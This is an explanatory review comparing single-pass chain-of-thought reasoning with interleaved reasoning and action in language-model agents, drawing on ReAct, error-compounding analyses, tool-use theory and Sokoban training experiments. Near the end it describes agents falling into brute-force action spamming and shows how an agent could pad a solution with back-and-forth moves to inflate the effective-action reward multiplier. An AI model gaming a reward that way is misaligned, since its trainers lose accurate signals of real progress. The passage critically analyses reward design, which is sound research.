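# Reasoning in one long chain of thought or between actions: efficiency, internal world models and generalisation in language-model agents

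## The two ways of reasoning and the three claims about them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions in an environment such as a game, a web browser or a folder of code. Before acting, the model usually writes out some reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. It can do all its reasoning at the start and commit to a complete plan, or it can reason a little, act, look at the result and reason again. Supporters of alternating between reasoning and action claim that it wastes less computation, that it teaches the model how its environment behaves, and that the resulting skill carries over to other tasks.

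Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from 1981, shows the difference on a small scale. The player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. A box moves only if the square beyond it is free, the player can push only one box at a time, and nobody can pull. Here is a puzzle with one box:

```
# # # # # #
# P . . . #
# . B . . #
# . . G . #
# # # # # #
```

In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed language models Sokoban boards in which P is the player, B the box, G the target, # a wall and a dot an empty square. The command "move" makes the player walk, and "push" shifts a box. Five commands solve the puzzle: move down, push right, move up, move right, push down.

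A model that plans in one go writes the whole list of moves before any of them is carried out. Each push moves both the player and the box, so the model has to keep track of two positions in its chain of thought. Suppose it miscounts the columns and writes "push right" twice. The box ends up against the right-hand wall, where the player can't get behind it to push it back. The final "push down" then moves the box into the corner, where it is stuck. The model gets no feedback showing the mistake until the list has run.

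A model that works in turns might send only "move down, push right" and get this board back:

```
# # # # # #
# . . . . #
# . P B . #
# . . G . #
# # # # # #
```

The box now sits directly above the target. The model can see from the board that one push down will solve the puzzle, whatever it believed about the columns before. But if its first turn had included both pushes to the right, the puzzle would have been lost before the model saw the board again. Feedback arrives after the action, so it can correct a mistaken belief but can't undo an irreversible move.

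### Definitions

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the model's input at a given moment, which consists of the task, the observations so far and some or all of the model's earlier output. A model writes by sampling each token from a probability distribution that depends on the context, so it can produce a different plan each time it attempts the same puzzle.

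Write $x$ for the task and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. In single-pass reasoning the model samples one text, $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, which holds both the chain of thought and the full plan. Nothing from the environment enters while the model is writing. In interleaved reasoning, the record of an attempt looks like this, in the notation of Shu and colleagues:

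$$y = (o_1, T_1, A_1, o_2, T_2, A_2, \dots, o_L, T_L, A_L)$$

Here $o_t$ is an observation, $T_t$ a thought and $A_t$ a set of one or more actions. Each thought can draw on everything before it in the sequence. One round of observation, thought and action is a turn, and the turn budget is the largest number of turns the agent may take.

Single-pass reasoning is then the case $L = 1$. The definition doesn't limit the length of a thought, so an interleaving agent can still think for thousands of tokens on every turn. Usage varies. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, uses "single pass" for an answer with no chain of thought. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the AI company MiniMax, reserves "interleaved thinking" for agents that also keep their earlier thoughts in the context on later turns (retained reasoning).

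A world model is whatever in a model lets it predict how an environment will respond to an action. In the puzzle above, it lets the model predict where the box will be after "push right" without running the game. It need not be a separate component or resemble a picture of the board. When a model can predict by reasoning what it previously had to find out by acting, researchers say it has internalised that part of the environment.

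Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times, a rule scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. The standard formula for the direction of the adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $R$ is the reward for one attempt and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward that the model would expect on that task. Attempts that beat the baseline become more likely and the rest become less likely. If the only reward is for solving the puzzle, a single-pass model gets one score for one long text, while an interleaved model gets one score for a whole sequence of thoughts and actions.

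### From worked examples to thinking between tool calls

Chain of thought began as a prompting method. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems with the steps spelled out. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, where an ordinary prompt would give only the answer. Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of school maths problems. In two control experiments, models that wrote a row of dots in place of the steps did about as well as models that answered directly, and so did models that gave their reasoning after the answer. Extra output alone therefore didn't explain the gain, which required meaningful steps written before the answer.

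Later that year, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) objected in *ReAct* that this kind of reasoning is "not grounded in the external world". A model that misremembers a fact will build on the error, and nothing in the process stops it. To fix this, they let the model mix thoughts with actions. Formally, they enlarged the set of available actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought is an action from $\mathcal{L}$, which changes the context but not the environment.

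They tested this on two question sets, giving Google's PaLM-540B a simple tool for searching Wikipedia. HotpotQA contains questions that draw on two or more articles, and in Fever the model has to judge whether a claim is true. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority vote over 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
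| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Interleaved (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Interleaved, with the vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with interleaving as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Interleaving reasoning with actions scored higher than a single chain of thought on Fever and slightly lower on HotpotQA. Against a vote over 21 chain-of-thought attempts, its lead on Fever shrank to half a point and its deficit on HotpotQA grew to six points, so the result already depended on how much computation each method used. Combinations of the two methods scored highest, and they matched the 21-attempt vote with only three to five chain-of-thought samples.

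Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of failures with chain of thought alone and none with interleaving, because the model had access to Wikipedia. But interleaving added other errors. Faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47%, including cases where the model repeated the same thought and action in a loop, and another 23% of failures followed from searches that returned nothing useful.

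Interleaved prompting beat earlier systems trained by imitation or RL by 34 percentage points on the household text game ALFWorld and by 10 on the simulated shop WebShop, but the reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt that performance. If that is right, the early game results are poor evidence that interleaving itself helps.

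Prompting was a weak test of interleaving because the models had not been trained to alternate between reasoning and acting. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller PaLM models on HotpotQA, interleaving performed worst of four methods, but it performed best after they trained the models on 3,000 successful examples.

The next large step was longer thinking. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained with RL to use its chain of thought productively. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, it averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent thinking. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason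 from automatic rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no human-written reasoning to copy. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a successor that was first trained on a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning to address this.

These models mostly thought first and answered afterwards. The two lines of work met when developers gave reasoning models tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (April 2025) introduced tool calls for models that produce "a long internal chain of thought" before responding. Thinking between tool calls was at first optional on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* tells developers to turn it on with a setting dated May 2025. It has since become standard. It is now automatic on every Anthropic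 model that adjusts how much it thinks, and nobody can turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists thinking between tool calls as an ability of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request to run without reasoning.

An agent built on a current model therefore usually does both. It is still unclear how the agent should divide its effort between thought and action, and which of the two it should practise in training.

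### Visible and hidden environments

The answer depends heavily on what the model knows at the start. In Sokoban the model sees the whole board and the rules are fixed. If $s$ is the current board, $a$ an action and $f$ the rules, the next board is $f(s, a)$, so a model that knows $s$ and $f$ can work out every later board. In principle, the board returned after a push contains no new information. It can still help by saving the model the work of computing $f$ and by exposing a slip like the miscounted column. But the model could also compute $f$ correctly and catch its slips by thinking more carefully, so a fully visible puzzle is a demanding test of interleaving. All three environments that Shu and colleagues used (Sokoban, a maze and a small taxi game) are fully visible, because the model receives a complete map as text.

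In other tasks, the agent starts without information it needs. Yao and colleagues gave their model the HotpotQA questions without the articles that contain the answers. If the model doesn't have a needed fact in memory, it can't get it by thinking, but it might find it by searching. The rules can also be hidden, as in a game without instructions, where the player has to press a key to learn what it does and any plan made in a single pass is guesswork. When an interleaved agent wins on such tasks, the result shows that the missing information is useful, but leaves open whether interleaving is a better way to reason about information the agent already has.

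The boundary is not sharp. Which facts count as hidden depends on the model, since PaLM answered 29% of the HotpotQA questions from memory. Software falls in between, because an agent may be able to read every line of a program and still need far less work to run it than to predict its output.

### The three claims

Shu and colleagues make all three claims together, but they are separate, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

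The efficiency claim is based on the idea that a wrong assumption early in a long chain of thought can spoil thousands of tokens of later work, while an observation might expose the mistake sooner. A parallel claim about training is that several short steps with feedback may teach a model more than one long, noisy attempt. The efficiency claim would gain support if interleaved agents solved more tasks on the same token budget, or as many on a smaller one. It would lose support if single-pass reasoning caught up when given the same budget, whether for a longer chain of thought or for several attempts. The comparison depends heavily on what is counted. Counting only the tokens that the model writes leaves out those that it reads, and an interleaved agent rereads its growing context on every turn. Actions also have drawbacks that token counts don't measure, since some are slow and some, such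 as a push into a corner, can't be undone.

Success with feedback is weak evidence for the claim about world models, because an agent can react to each new board without being able to predict any of them. It is stronger evidence if a model trained with feedback can then solve, in a single pass, puzzles that used to take it several turns. Even this is indirect, since the model might have learned good habits, such as keeping boxes away from walls, without getting better at prediction. The most direct test is to give the model an action, ask it to predict the next state, and compare its answer with what the environment does. The claim would be weakened if predictions were no more accurate after interactive training than after the same amount of single-pass training, or if performance collapsed whenever the feedback stopped.

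Generalisation comes in degrees. A model trained on small Sokoban boards might do better on larger boards, in a different game, or on mathematics problems. Improvement on similar tasks doesn't guarantee improvement on less similar ones, and a model could predict Sokoban perfectly without having learned anything useful elsewhere. An improvement over the untrained model could also come from RL of any kind, or from more practice at thinking. To show that interleaving caused it, an experiment needs a second model trained on the same puzzles, with the same amount of computation, to write out whole plans. The claim that interleaving generalises better fails if the second model improves just as much on the new tasks.

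## Theory: when feedback helps and when thinking is enough

### Open and closed loops

Control engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop controllers. An open-loop controller carries out a fixed list of commands without measuring their effect, like a toaster that heats for two minutes whatever the bread looks like. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the result and adjusts its next command. Single-pass reasoning in a language model is open-loop control, and interleaved reasoning is closed-loop control.

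Suppose the environment moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is chance. An open-loop planner fixes all its actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at the start. A closed-loop planner chooses each action after observing the effects of the earlier ones. An optimal closed-loop planner never does worse than an open-loop one, since it could ignore its observations and follow the best fixed plan. It does no better than that plan if it knows $s_1$ and $f$ from the start and chance plays no part, as on a fully visible Sokoban board.

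Outside that case, the gain from feedback depends on how much the observations change what the agent does, and an agent that ignores them gains nothing. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) derives an upper limit on how much feedback can reduce the expected loss on a task. The limit depends on the mutual information between the actions and the states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

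A language model can fall short of the perfect planner because it lacks a fact, makes mistakes in working out $f$, or runs out of tokens before it has finished. Feedback can help in all three cases, but in different ways and with different limits.

### Facts that thinking cannot reveal

Suppose a lock has a three-digit code, clicks when the agent presses the correct next digit, and ignores wrong digits. An agent that hears the clicks needs at most 10 presses per digit, so at most 30 in total and 16.5 on average. If the lock is silent, the agent has to try whole codes, up to 1,000 of them and about 500 on average. Thinking longer shortens neither search, because all codes are equally likely at the start and the agent can learn more only by pressing digits.

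The click helps because it lets the agent guess the three digits one at a time instead of all at once. Identifying one code among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. The first press on the clicking lock gives 0.47 bits on average, while the first full code tried on the silent lock gives 0.011.

Now suppose a note beside the lock reads "17 × 23". An agent that can multiply works out 391 and opens even the silent lock on the first attempt. The note already determined the code, and thinking turned the note's contents into a form the agent could use.

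The general argument takes one line. Call the hidden fact $h$, and let $C$ be everything the model has to go on, including what it learned in training. The model produces its thought $T$ from $C$ alone, so

$$P(h \mid C, T) = P(h \mid C).$$

Someone who had already drawn every conclusion from $C$ would learn nothing more about $h$ by reading $T$. An observation can still provide new information about $h$, because it comes from the environment, which depends on $h$.

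Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the same principle, known as the data-processing inequality, to agents that pass messages to one another. If the messages $M$ come only from the context $C$, the lowest error rate achievable from $M$ is no lower than the lowest achievable from $C$. Their experiment compared a single chain of thought with an arrangement that divided the same number of thinking tokens among successive steps, each passing its results to the next. No new information arrived between the steps. With 500 thinking tokens, the single chain scored an average of 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the divided one scored 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the divided one scored higher, though that budget left hardly any room to reason. Dividing the reasoning into steps therefore helped little by itself,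 so an interleaved agent's advantage has to come mainly from what it observes between steps.

The inequality describes an ideal reader of $C$, but real models overlook things, especially in long contexts. Tran and Kiela include this in their analysis and conclude that a well-organised series of messages may then beat a single pass. Likewise, an observation can help a real model even when $C$ already implied it.

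Planning with hidden facts has a standard formal description, the partially observable Markov decision process, which *ComplexMCP* (2026) uses for language-model agents that call tools. The agent can't see the full state, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possibility, and updates it after every observation. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, applies this to games whose rules are hidden. Let $b(h)$ be the belief in possibility $h$ before an action $a$, and let $o$ and $o'$ be the observations before and after it. The new belief is

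$$b'(h) = \frac{b(h)\,P(o' \mid o, a, h)}{\sum_{g} b(g)\,P(o' \mid o, a, g)},$$

where the sum runs over all the possibilities $g$.

On the clicking lock, all 1,000 codes are equally likely at first. A silent first press rules out 100 of them, and a click rules out 900. Both versions of the lock start with the same 10 bits of uncertainty, but the clicking lock takes at most 30 presses, while the other can take up to 1,000 codes. This suggests that the number of actions needed also depends on how much each action reveals. Liew argues that a planner which commits to its best guess after the first observation wastes actions in proportion to its remaining uncertainty, which seems too simple given this difference.

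An agent can therefore benefit from acting only to learn. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, found that the best controller for a system with unknown parameters does some of this probing, and they weighed the benefits of an experiment against its drawbacks. But probing helps only if the agent can recover from a wrong action. If a wrong press jams the lock permanently, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it with or without the click.

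### Errors that multiply

Sokoban has no hidden information, but a single-pass planner has to simulate how each move changes the board. Suppose the model simulates each move correctly with probability $p$, makes mistakes independently, and never corrects one. A plan of $n$ moves is then correct with probability $p^n$. For a 60-move plan, this probability is about 55% if accuracy per move is 99%, and about 5% if it is 95%.

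Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest plan that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate on each move has an even chance of getting 69 moves in a row right, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of getting 693 right. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer plans.

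Suppose the agent makes 10 moves, looks at the board, and redoes those 10 moves if they went wrong. A block of 10 succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, which is 90% in the first case and 60% in the second. Completing six blocks then takes on average $6/0.904 \approx 6.6$ attempts in the first case and $6/0.599 \approx 10$ in the second, while an error-free agent would need 6. The table compares this with restarting the whole plan after each failure.

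| | 99% accuracy per move | 95% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one 60-move plan is wholly right | 55% | 5% |
| Average moves written, restarting the whole plan | 110 | about 1,300 |
| Average moves written, checking every 10 moves | 66 | 100 |
| Average moves written, checking every move | 61 | 63 |

With blocks of $m$ moves, the average number of moves written is $n p^{-m}$, which grows exponentially with the distance between checks. If each check takes as much work as writing $k$ moves, the total becomes $n(1 + k/m)p^{-m}$. For $k = 5$, the block length that takes the least work is about 20 moves at 99% accuracy and about 8 at 95%, so a more accurate model should think further ahead between checks. At 99%, checking after every move takes three times as much work as a single check at the end.

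This analysis assumes that the agent can return to the start of a failed block. If every mistake is fatal, as when a box gets stuck in a corner, the agent finishes 55% or 5% of the time however often it checks. Intermediate cases matter more in practice. If a model with 95% accuracy checks after every move and one mistake in ten is fatal, it completes 60 moves 73% of the time, compared with 5% when every mistake is fatal.

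Earlier research on imitation learning reached a similar conclusion. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. Over $T$ steps, its extra loss can reach $T^2\epsilon$, because one error may lead to situations the expert never demonstrated. If the learner instead errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it meets itself, the bound is $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert then takes over. With $T = 60$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bounds are 36 and $0.6u$. If the expert can recover in a few steps, $u$ is small, but otherwise it can be as large as 60, which makes the second bound 36 as well.

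This learner gets feedback by observing the new state after every action, but it can still fail badly if it doesn't know what to do after a mistake. Ross and colleagues addressed this by having the expert label the situations that the learner's own actions led to. RL also trains a model on its own attempts, which is one reason to expect more from interleaving in trained agents than in prompted ones. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no imitation algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps, even if it interacts with the environment as it learns.

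Two papers keep the idea that longer tasks are riskier, but neither supports the assumption behind $p^n$ that every token is an equal and independent risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that mistakes concentrate in a few decisive tokens and that models often correct themselves. If only 6 moves in a 60-move plan are hard, each with 95% accuracy, and the rest never fail, the plan succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 5% if all 60 are that hard. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute errors on long repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up earlier text. These inaccuracies add up and cause an error once they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter formula fitted most of the results they collected from Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

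Sinha and colleagues measured the decline directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The prompt supplied the plan and the facts, so a model could fail only by looking up a number or adding incorrectly. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Without thinking, though, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the run. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, models made more new errors, but versions trained to think before answering were unaffected.

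In that experiment the models worked in turns but never learned whether their totals were right. Working in turns protects against errors only if the observations expose them. Otherwise it may do harm, because the model's earlier mistakes stay in its context. Looking ahead remains difficult even with useful feedback. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model became less accurate when it had to predict the next three actions instead of one, even with the results of earlier tool calls. A robotics review, *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), warns that a language model can make a new mistake each time it replans, although engineers generally believe that more frequent replanning makes a robot more robust.

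A model can also catch errors without any feedback from the environment. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. They told a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which strategy to follow and gave each move to a fresh call, which saw only the current position and the previous move. That call had to supply both the next move and the resulting position. The system drew several answers for each move, threw out those that were overlong or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If a right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right one with probability

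$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $k = 3$, this is 99.985%, which would raise the success rate of a 60-move plan from 5% to 99%. Voting takes about 200 sampled moves, twice as many as checking every 10 moves in the real environment. But it happens before the action, so it can also prevent fatal mistakes, which feedback can't undo. It fails if the model tends to make the same mistake every time, because the wrong move then wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model a known strategy, so their result is about carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

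### Leaving the computation to the environment

Some answers follow from what the model knows but take too many tokens to work out. A tool that runs programs can compute them instead. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that such tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach.

Lin and Xu start from a theorem, proved by others, that RL with automatic rewards can't add texts to a model's support. The support is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above zero. The theorem excludes very little, because the standard formula for choosing tokens gives every token a positive probability. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which contains only texts with a probability of at least some threshold $\varepsilon$.

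Their first theorem states that, for some problems and some $\varepsilon$, the empirical support of a model with a tool strictly contains that of the same model without one. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random string of $r$ bits for each new input and repeats that string if asked again. A model with access to the box simply looks up the string. A model without it has to guess, so for a solution $y^*$ that contains the string,

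$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-r}.$$

For large $r$, this falls below any useful threshold. But the oracle's answer is a hidden fact, like the code of the lock, so the proof restates the information argument. A Python interpreter's output, by contrast, follows from the program, and a patient enough reader could work it out by hand. The proof that nothing is lost is also loose. It relies on the fact that a model with a tool could write any text solution without calling it, but a particular trained model may call the tool so often that the probability of some text solutions drops below $\varepsilon$.

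Lin and Xu's second theorem concerns computation under a fixed token budget $B$, which covers the prompt, the model's writing and everything that passes to and from the tool. They group solutions that use the same algorithm into one strategy. A strategy belongs to the feasible support if at least one text expressing it has positive probability under the model and fits within $B$. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes a few dozen tokens, while checking them one by one in prose takes at least ten million. So for every $B$ there is a problem size beyond which the program fits but the prose doesn't, and the model with the tool has strategies that the text-only model lacks.

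The result depends on how Lin and Xu define a strategy. A model can't add the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time in prose, but it can get the answer in one line with the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Lin and Xu would count the formula as a different strategy, so a model that can't carry out one strategy may still solve the problem. The budget also excludes the computer's running time, and the definition doesn't account for how likely the model is to find the short program.

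They tested the idea on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, allowing up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They measured pass@k, the chance, as a percentage, that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With enough attempts, a text-only model should catch up if the tool only makes good solutions more frequent, but the gap should persist if the tool makes new solutions reachable.

| Problem set | Attempts | With Python | Text only |
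|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 1 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 256 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

On the hard Omni-MATH problems, the model with Python led the text-only model by 15 points with one attempt and by 14 with 256. It could solve 15.4% of these problems that the text-only model could not, but failed on 1.8% that the text-only model could solve. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the remaining gaps there amount to two or three problems. Lin and Xu describe the model with Python as RL-trained and the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the tool and how much from the training.

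The model with Python rarely alternated between reasoning and running code. On AIME 2025 it made its first call after about 4,000 tokens and ran code 1.3 times per problem on average. When Lin and Xu changed the training to favour earlier calls, the first call moved up to about 1,000 tokens and the average rose to 3.3 runs per problem, but accuracy stayed the same. The gain on these problems therefore seems to have come from having Python available, not from calling it earlier or more often.

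In an informal appendix, Lin and Xu extend the argument to games and other interactive environments, where each response from the environment acts as a kind of oracle. This is right when the rules are hidden, but the argument is much weaker for a visible puzzle with known rules, because the model can compute the next board itself. The saving in tokens is also smaller, because Sokoban carries out only the moves that the agent writes, whereas one call to Python can run a loop ten million times. The returned board also uses part of the token budget, so thinking is more efficient if the model can track a push in fewer tokens than it takes to print the board.

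### What a chain of thought can compute

Language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Without a chain of thought, a transformer can do only as much sequential work as those layers allow, however long the input is. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

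Tracking changes step by step probably lies outside that class. An example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffling instructions. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), theorists widely believe that circuits of fixed depth can't do this for arbitrarily long lists. A transformer can do it if it writes down the arrangement as it goes, because each written token gives it another pass through its layers. With $T$ tokens, it can perform about $T$ computations in sequence.

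Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the power grows with the length of the chain. They proved that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. Each token records one step of the machine. To find out what a memory cell contains, the model looks back to the last step at which the machine visited that cell. A model tracking Sokoban could work in a similar way, by looking back to the last move that changed a square. The results for an input of length $n$ are:

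| Length of the chain of thought | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ tokens | Little more, if anything |
| About $n$ tokens | Any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

A Sokoban board of fixed size has a finite number of arrangements, so the game is a finite automaton whose inputs are moves. A chain of thought can simulate it with a length proportional to the number of moves. Larger boards need longer chains, but the length stays polynomial because the rules are easy to compute. In principle, then, a model given the board and the rules can work out by reasoning everything it would otherwise observe after each move.

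The chain's length is a drawback. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for an idealised kind of transformer, that many algorithmic problems need a chain at least proportional to the length of the input. This agrees with Lin and Xu's theorem, which fixes the token budget while the problem grows, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal let the chain grow with the problem. Which result matters in practice depends on the size of the task. At 100 tokens per simulated move, a 60-move plan takes 6,000 tokens, which would fit within Lin and Xu's limit of 16,384, but a loop of ten million steps would not.

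Simulating a given plan is also much easier than finding a good one. Solving Sokoban boards of arbitrary size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every board in polynomial time. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that chains of thought of polynomial length can't solve NP-hard problems unless P = NP, which most theorists doubt. Acting in turns doesn't remove this limit. If a deterministic agent could solve every board in a polynomial number of turns, a computer could simulate both the agent and the game in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP. The environment shows the agent what a push did, but the agent still has to choose which push to make.

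These theorems are about what some setting of a model's weights could do without error. They don't show that training finds such a setting, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a slightly idealised architecture. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues give a rough idea of how far trained models get. When adding up many numbers in a single turn, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six steps without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, which thinks first, managed over 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. By the $p^n$ formula, that corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, at which a 60-step plan would succeed more than 99% of the time. Adding numbers is simpler than tracking boxes and walls, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to Sokoban. Still, the result suggests that compounding error is a weaker argument for feedback than it was when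 models made a mistake every 20 or 100 steps.

The argument for thinking alone holds only if the model knows $f$. If nobody states the rules, the model has to learn them by acting, either during the attempt or earlier in training.

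## Training experiments: planning everything at once or acting turn by turn

A model that gets an environment's rules wrong can improve with practice. It can write out entire plans and learn only whether each one succeeded, or it can act in turns and see how the board changes after each turn. Shu and colleagues trained the same model in both ways, then had every version solve puzzles in a single turn without feedback. This test favours the model that practised entire plans, which was trained under the same conditions. Even so, the model that practised in turns solved clearly more puzzles in two of the three games, and it led in all three after the researchers modified its training.

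### The set-up

Every version started from an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba Qwen3 model that Shu and colleagues had fine-tuned on their own general and reasoning data. They trained it separately on each game. The Sokoban boards were 7 by 7 squares with two boxes. The mazes were 11 by 11, with the player in a corner and the exit as far away as possible. In Taxi, the agent drives around a 5 by 5 grid with walls, picks up a passenger and drops them off at a given destination.

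In each round of training, the model made eight attempts at each of 32 puzzles. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of RL that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward at every point in an attempt. With the settings that Shu and colleagues chose, each token $t$ receives the score

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the attempt's final reward and $V_\phi(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction from everything up to that point. The prediction serves as the baseline $b$ in the standard RL formula, so a negative score makes a token less likely.

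Observations can make these scores more precise. Suppose a success is worth 1, the critic gives an attempt a 60% chance, and the agent then pushes a box into a corner. The attempt fails, so the push and everything before it score about −0.6. The next board shows the trapped box and the critic's prediction drops to nearly zero, so the later tokens score about zero and training barely changes them. In a single-pass plan, the critic would have to detect the mistake from the text alone. If it failed to, training would also discourage sensible moves that came later. This is one way feedback could make training more efficient, as Shu and colleagues claim, although they don't measure it.

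At first, the interactive agent could take up to 30 turns, with several actions in each. It could write at most 12,000 tokens per turn and 16,000 per attempt. For the final test, Shu and colleagues set aside 256 puzzles per game and gave each model eight attempts at each puzzle, with one turn per attempt.

### Two changes to interactive training

Plain interactive training often led agents to use brute force, trying large numbers of actions until something worked. Agents also came to rely on the board returned after each action instead of working out what would happen. A reward for solving the puzzle discourages neither habit. In a maze, where every step is reversible, an agent that wanders into dead ends and back out gets the same reward as one that plans its route.

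Shu and colleagues made two changes and named the result WMAct, short for "world-model internalization through efficient interaction and active reasoning". One change multiplies the reward by the share of actions that had any effect:

$$R_{\text{scaled}} = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions in the attempt and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number that changed the state. If 15 of 20 actions changed the state, the agent keeps 0.75 of its reward. Walking into a wall or pushing a box that can't move doesn't change the state. An agent that sends several actions at once has to keep track of its position to avoid such mistakes, so the rule encourages a little prediction.

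The rule discourages bumping into walls but not wandering. Shu and colleagues consider it hard to exploit because the environment decides whether the state has changed, but a step left followed by a step right changes the state twice. An agent with 15 effective actions out of 20 could add 20 steps back and forth and raise its multiplier from 0.75 to 35/40, or 0.875. The multiplier also ignores length, so solutions of 10 and 100 moves get the same multiplier if every move changes something.

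The other change tightens the turn limit as training goes on. Every $\tau$ rounds, the new limit becomes the midpoint between the average number of turns in recent attempts, $\bar{L}$, and the largest number, $L'_{\max}$:

$$L_{\max} = \frac{\bar{L} + L'_{\max}}{2}.$$

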